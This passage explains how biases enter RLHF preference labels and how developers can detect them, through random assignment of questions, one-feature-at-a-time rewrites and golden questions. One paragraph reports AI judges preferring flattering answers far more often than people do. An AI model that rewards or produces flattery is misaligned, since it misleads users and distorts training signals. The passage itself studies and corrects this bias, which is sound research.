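Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call randomised experiments the gold standard, as they are in medicine. Their example of medical experts and laypeople shows why. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, and experts choose the more technical answer 80% of the time and laypeople 30%, whatever the question. When people write their own questions, experts write 90% of the specialised ones and laypeople write 90% of the everyday ones. On separate questions that contain a false belief, both groups choose the answer that agrees with the belief 60% of the time.

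| | People judge answers to their own questions | Developer assigns questions at random |
|---|---|---|
| Technical answer chosen, specialised questions | 75% | 55% |
| Technical answer chosen, everyday questions | 35% | 55% |
| Agreeing answer chosen, questions with a false belief | 60% | 60% |

When people judge answers to their own questions, their labels make it look as if specialised questions call for technical language. A reward model would learn this, and a layperson with a specialised question would get an answer that most laypeople dislike. Assigning questions to annotators at random removes this false pattern because it breaks the link between the questions and every trait of the annotators, including traits nobody has thought of. The developer therefore doesn't need to know who is an expert, or even that expertise matters.

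The 55% is still an average of two groups that want different things, so the developer can't learn from random assignment which answer suits which user. Random assignment also doesn't make an unrepresentative pool representative. And the person who wrote a question usually knows best what they meant by it, so having a stranger judge the answers loses some of that information.

Random assignment leaves the preference for agreeing answers at 60%, because every annotator has the same bias on every question. Randomising the order of tasks would only partly correct for the strain described in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. It would stop strain from falling mainly on certain questions, but if most annotators were under strain all day, their average choice would still shift.

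### Changing one feature at a time

A developer can test whether annotators share a preference for a feature by varying that feature and keeping the rest of the answer as constant as possible. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, including flattery, and then rewrite each result to remove the feature. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any accidental effects of rewriting would be present in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

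Across the features, the tested models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. AI judges preferred the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. The researchers then reduced reward models' disagreement with people to 32.5% by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated version always lost. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes a related method, CROME, which creates pairs by changing features that should affect the reward, so that those features influence it more.

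However, as with golden questions, someone has to think of the feature first, and some features are hard to isolate. For example, rewriting a false answer to make it true also changes its content. Controlled variation measures how much a feature affects choices, but not whether it should. In both goldfish worlds, annotators choosing between two equally accurate answers would favour the one that agreed more warmly with the user.

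Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a person who repeatedly chooses among options that sometimes succeed, but who consistently misses one success in five. To this person, an option that succeeds half the time seems to succeed 40% of the time. Their choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose options really do succeed a fifth less often, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two people apart.

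The observer could test for confirmation bias by making an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person would lose confidence in it, while someone with strong confirmation bias would explain the failures away and keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that this test can expose such a bias in someone who is already confident in the option. But it does not expose a person who misses some successes, because that person sees failures correctly. A test has to act on the part of the judgement that the bias affects, so the developer needs some idea of what the bias might be.

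An outside check on correctness, like a random set of golden questions, could reveal that annotators often choose false answers, even if nobody yet knows why. It would not reveal a bias in matters of taste, where there is no fact to check.

After verifying that the goldfish claim is false, the developer could show annotators the evidence and let them choose again. If most switched to the correction, they probably valued accuracy and had missed the error. If they kept the agreeing answer, they might value agreement, or the agreement might still be swaying them. Either interpretation depends on assuming that people's choices reflect their values better when they know more. This is a reasonable normative assumption, but the labels cannot confirm it.
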